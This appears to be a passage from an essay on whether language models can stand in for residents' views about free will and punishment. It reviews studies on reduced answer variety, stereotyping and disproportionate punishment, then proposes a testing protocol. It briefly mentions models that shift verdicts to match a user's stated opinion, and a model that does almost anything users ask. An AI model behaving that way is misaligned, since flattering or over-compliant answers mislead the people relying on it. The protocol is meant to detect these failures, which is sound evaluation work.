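The town might want to save time by having a model predict what its residents would say. Researchers call a set of such predicted answers a silicon sample. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested the idea on 277 philosophers who had made their views public. They gave each model a philosopher's institution, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but not their views, and asked it to answer 100 PhilPapers questions as that person.

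The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured how much they varied on each question. The average variance was 0.062 among the real philosophers, 1.4 to 2.4 times as large as among the simulated ones, where it ranged from 0.026 with GPT-5.1 to 0.043 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The seven models also included GPT-4o and four small open models, one a retrained version of another. Free will was not among the five easiest or five hardest questions to predict. Capital punishment was among the five hardest, which is worrying for anyone who wants to predict what people think about Jeremy.

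The models also relied on stereotypes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's simulations, specialising in philosophy of religion correlated at 0.71 with libertarianism about free will. Among the 277 real philosophers, no correlation between background and opinion was above 0.57. The stereotype has some basis, since most specialists in philosophy of religion are theists and theists are more often libertarians. But a model that relies on such stereotypes might describe Ruth as believing that desert requires undetermined control because she goes to church, when she may never have thought about it.

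Some of the lost variety comes from asking for a single best guess. Suppose the philosophers' profiles contain no clues to their views, so the model has only the overall proportions to go on: about 59% compatibilists, 19% libertarians, 11% skeptics and 11% something else. If it always makes its best guess, compatibilism, it will be right 59% of the time, but all 277 simulated philosophers will be compatibilists. If it instead picks answers at random in those proportions, the group will look realistic, but the model will be right about individuals only 41% of the time (0.59² + 0.19² + 0.11² + 0.11²). So a town that chooses the model with the most accurate guesses may choose one that leaves out libertarians. Best guesses also exaggerate stereotypes, because the model assigns a view held by a small majority of a group to everyone in it.

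Shi and Haupt set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its answers, to zero, the lowest value. They leave the question of how much a higher temperature would help to later research. Some evidence already suggests that raising it isn't a complete solution. Almeida and colleagues reran eight studies of moral and legal judgment on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, using high temperatures to get more varied answers. The models still tended to exaggerate the effects that researchers had found in people, partly because the models' answers varied less than people's.

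The problem also arises with groups other than philosophers. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares real answers to an American election survey with answers simulated by GPT-4 and a large Llama model. On abortion, more than 95% of members gave the same answer in 40% of the real demographic groups. When either model simulated the same groups, 80% of them showed that level of agreement.

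Even when a model includes a minority's view, it may represent the minority's reasons poorly. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares human-written and model-written essays that argue for the same main conclusion. Telling a model to write as different people raised the share of distinct supporting arguments to only 18.4% on average, well below the human rate. The models also tended to use abstract frameworks and hedged generalities rather than specific cases. One libertarian in the town might rely on the consequence argument and another on her belief that Jeremy has a soul, and a model could easily write the same paragraph about human dignity for both.

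### How models punish

Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so it is useful to test what models do when they can punish someone. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used a game in which one player divides 30 points between himself and another player. An observer with 10 points can then accept the division or give up points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The number of points the observer had to give up varied from 0 to 9. The first study compared 4,068 simulated observers, run on four models, with 1,017 people.

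The models punished far more often than people. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for a person, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the split went from equal to 16 to 14, then stayed about the same for more unequal splits. The price also affected the models less, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more.

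The game was anonymous and nobody played it twice with the same partner, so an observer could not get better treatment later by punishing. That makes it somewhat like asking about punishment that does no good. But the game has only one penalty, so it can't show whether a model would give a pickpocket the same sentence as a murderer. Points are also worth nothing to a language model, which may be why the number of points an observer had to give up to punish made so little difference. All four models are now old, and that number had more effect on the two that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Still, a model that treats a two-point difference like a ten-point one is a poor guide to proportionate sentences.

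Liu and colleagues also found that observers punished more if they first had to report how they felt. This effect was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. If a town asks its AI how it feels about a robbery before asking it for a sentence, the sentence may therefore be longer.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced emotions in models by either telling the model to adopt an emotion or adding a pattern associated with the emotion to its internal activity while it worked. In one set of experiments, a small model called Qwen3 chose between a certain payment and a gamble. Without an induced emotion, it nearly always took whichever was worth more on average. It almost never gambled when told to be afraid, and it gambled more when told to be angry, even if the gamble was worth less than the certain payment.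 Changing the internal activity had milder effects that looked more like those of emotions in people.

The result for anger concerns gambling, so we can't infer from it whether an angry description of the robbery, such as a prosecutor might give in a real case, would make a model think Jeremy deserved more. But it does make the possibility worth testing, particularly as Tak and colleagues conclude that the reasoning that makes models more rational also makes them more sensitive to induced emotion.

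Models that give similar answers on a questionnaire don't necessarily act alike either. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench tests models on 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Claude refuses tasks rather than lie, while Grok does almost anything users ask. A model's stated view of desert may likewise be a poor guide to the criminal sentences it recommends.

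### A procedure for testing a model

The protocol for labelling Ruth's judgment can be adapted to a model, with some changes. Understanding is less of a problem for models than for people. In the two studies behind *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, 81% of 585 people misinterpreted determinism. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* reports that language models understand deterministic stories better than people do. It also reports that their answers depend heavily on framing and question order, so a single answer from a model is nearly worthless as evidence.

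Models have probably also read about the supercomputer, Fred and Barney, and the man who burns down his house, along with what philosophers say about them, so a model might repeat the published result instead of judging the case. The town should use the old stories to compare results with earlier studies, and write new ones too. The table gives the parts of a new story about a man called Daniel. The story should also say that nobody else will ever learn how he was treated, and that he is about to move to an island where he can neither harm nor help anyone.

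| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| The world | If the universe started over, everyone would decide exactly as before. | If the universe started over, people might decide differently. |
| Compulsion | Daniel would have stopped if he had seen a good reason to. | Daniel had an urge so strong that nothing would have stopped him. |
| Upbringing | He grew up in a loving home. | He grew up with violence and neglect. |
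| The act | He steals $5,000 from a children's charity. | He gives the charity $5,000 of his savings. |

These make 16 stories. An irresistible urge settles what Daniel does even in an undetermined world, so the stories that combine the two should say that he is an exception. The tester can then compare pairs of stories that differ in only one respect. The main accounts predict the following for the theft.

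| Change in the story | If the model requires undetermined control | If it requires reasons-responsiveness | If it is a skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an undetermined to a determined world | Daniel stops deserving punishment | No change | He deserves none in either |
| From no urge to an irresistible one | He stops deserving punishment | He stops deserving punishment | He deserves none in either |
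| From a loving home to a violent one | Less punishment if the violence left fewer choices open | Less punishment if it weakened his grasp of moral reasons | He deserves none in either |

Only the first row separates Ruth's view from Omar's. A tester who varied only compulsion would find that the model excuses the compelled thief, as both Ruth and Omar would, and could wrongly report that it takes everyone's view into account. The stories about the gift show whether the model treats credit differently from blame. Wolf, for example, might praise Daniel even if he could not have refused to give, as long as he gave for good reasons. If the model does the same, its standard may be asymmetric rather than confused.

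The rest of the procedure is as follows.

1. Ask whether anyone in a determined universe can be morally responsible, as well as asking about Daniel. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that the conflict between such answers often lies within one person and not between different people. So when the model simulates a resident, it should answer both kinds of question as the same resident.
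2. Ask what Daniel deserves and what sentence the model would recommend, in separate conversations. If the model can see its first answer, it may adjust the second to match. In a third conversation, ask what anyone needs in order to deserve punishment. The three answers should fit together.
3. Repeat every question with different wording and in a different order. If half of 100 runs say that Daniel deserves punishment, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Repeating one prompt 100 times measures only the randomness in the model's answers, so it is better to write ten versions of the prompt and run each ten times.
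4. Have the user state a view. In one version the user is a libertarian, in another a compatibilist, in a third a skeptic, and in a fourth the user gives no opinion. With 16 stories and 100 runs of each, this comes to 6,400 answers.
5. Vary the tone. Describe the theft once in neutral language and once in the words of a furious victim, without changing any facts.

The fourth step needs some care because a good assistant should sometimes give different users different answers. If Ruth asks what follows from her own view, the model should reason from undetermined control. If she asks what the model thinks Daniel deserves, her opinion alone shouldn't change the answer, but a good argument may. The tester should therefore compare users who only say that they disagree with users who give a reason. The debate in which Gemini changed its vote suggests a further test, in which the user gives a false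 reason.

To test whether the model can represent other people, the town can give it half of Ruth's answers from her interview and have it predict the rest, with a probability for each. Its predictions should be more accurate than those it would make from only the label "libertarian" or her age and religion. The town can also have the model write a statement of her case and mix that statement with ones by real libertarians. If Ruth and others who share her view can pick out the model's version because it leaves out what matters to them, the model isn't ready to represent them.

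### Comparing the spread of answers

A model that predicts what the residents think should match the spread of their answers as well as the average. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that a model can match the average even when its answers vary too little, and that researchers seldom check for this. Suppose half of the residents think Jeremy deserves no prison and half think he deserves ten years. A model that predicts five years for every resident matches the average exactly but is off by five years for each of them.

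The variation ratio detects this, since it is 0.5 for the residents and 0 for the model. But it would also be 0.5 for a model that predicts two years for half of the residents and eight for the others, so it wouldn't detect that model's error. A better measure takes the difference, for each possible answer, between the share of residents who gave it and the share the model predicted, then adds up these differences (ignoring minus signs) and halves the total. The result is 0 if the two sets of answers match and 1 if they have nothing in common. Both models score 1 here.

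Respondents to the philosophers' survey could endorse several answers at once. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives each answer's share with and without these combined answers, so the tester should count the model's answers the same way.

The model's answers should vary as the residents' do only when it is describing people. When it recommends a sentence itself, it should give the same answer every time. Two men who commit the same robbery in the same circumstances shouldn't get different sentences because the model's sampling temperature was high.

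### Failures to look for

The evidence for the failures below is uneven. Some have turned up in published tests, and others are only reasonable guesses.

| Failure | How the test would reveal it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model presents a compatibilist default as neutral | It defines free will as acting on reasons without mentioning that others disagree | Observed in Opper's debates. Nobody has measured how common it is. |
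| The model erases a minority view | It predicts too few libertarians or skeptics, or denies that serious people hold their views | Observed. Simulated groups vary too little on many subjects, and one of Opper's debates contains an outright denial about free will. |
| The model's stated view doesn't match its sentences | It says that nobody deserves punishment, then adds years that protect nobody | Conjectured for desert |
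| The model's verdicts follow the user | Jeremy's sentence changes when the user merely states an opinion | Conjectured for desert. Freeborn warns that models' philosophical answers may shift under pressure. |
| The model ignores degrees of wrongdoing | Small and large wrongs get the same punishment | Observed in the game with unfair splits, but not in sentencing |
| Anger changes the model's verdict | The furious victim's version gets a longer sentence | Conjectured for sentencing. Induced anger did change a model's gambling. |

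One published conversation, *On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, comes close to showing a model adopt its user's view of free will. Claude worries that its endorsement of its own values may be a product of training. The user suggests compatibilism, and Claude replies, "Yes, actually. That does help." But the user also argues that nothing can control its own origins, so Claude may be responding to a good reason. The conversation is about Claude's autonomy, not about what anyone deserves.

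Retraining a model on people's answers may not fix these failures. Shi and Haupt trained a small Llama model to prefer the answers philosophers gave in 2009 over the opposite answers. The relationships between its answers to different questions became more realistic, but the variety of its answers fell by about 9%, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every simulated philosopher. A simpler remedy is for the town to have the model interview residents rather than answer for them.
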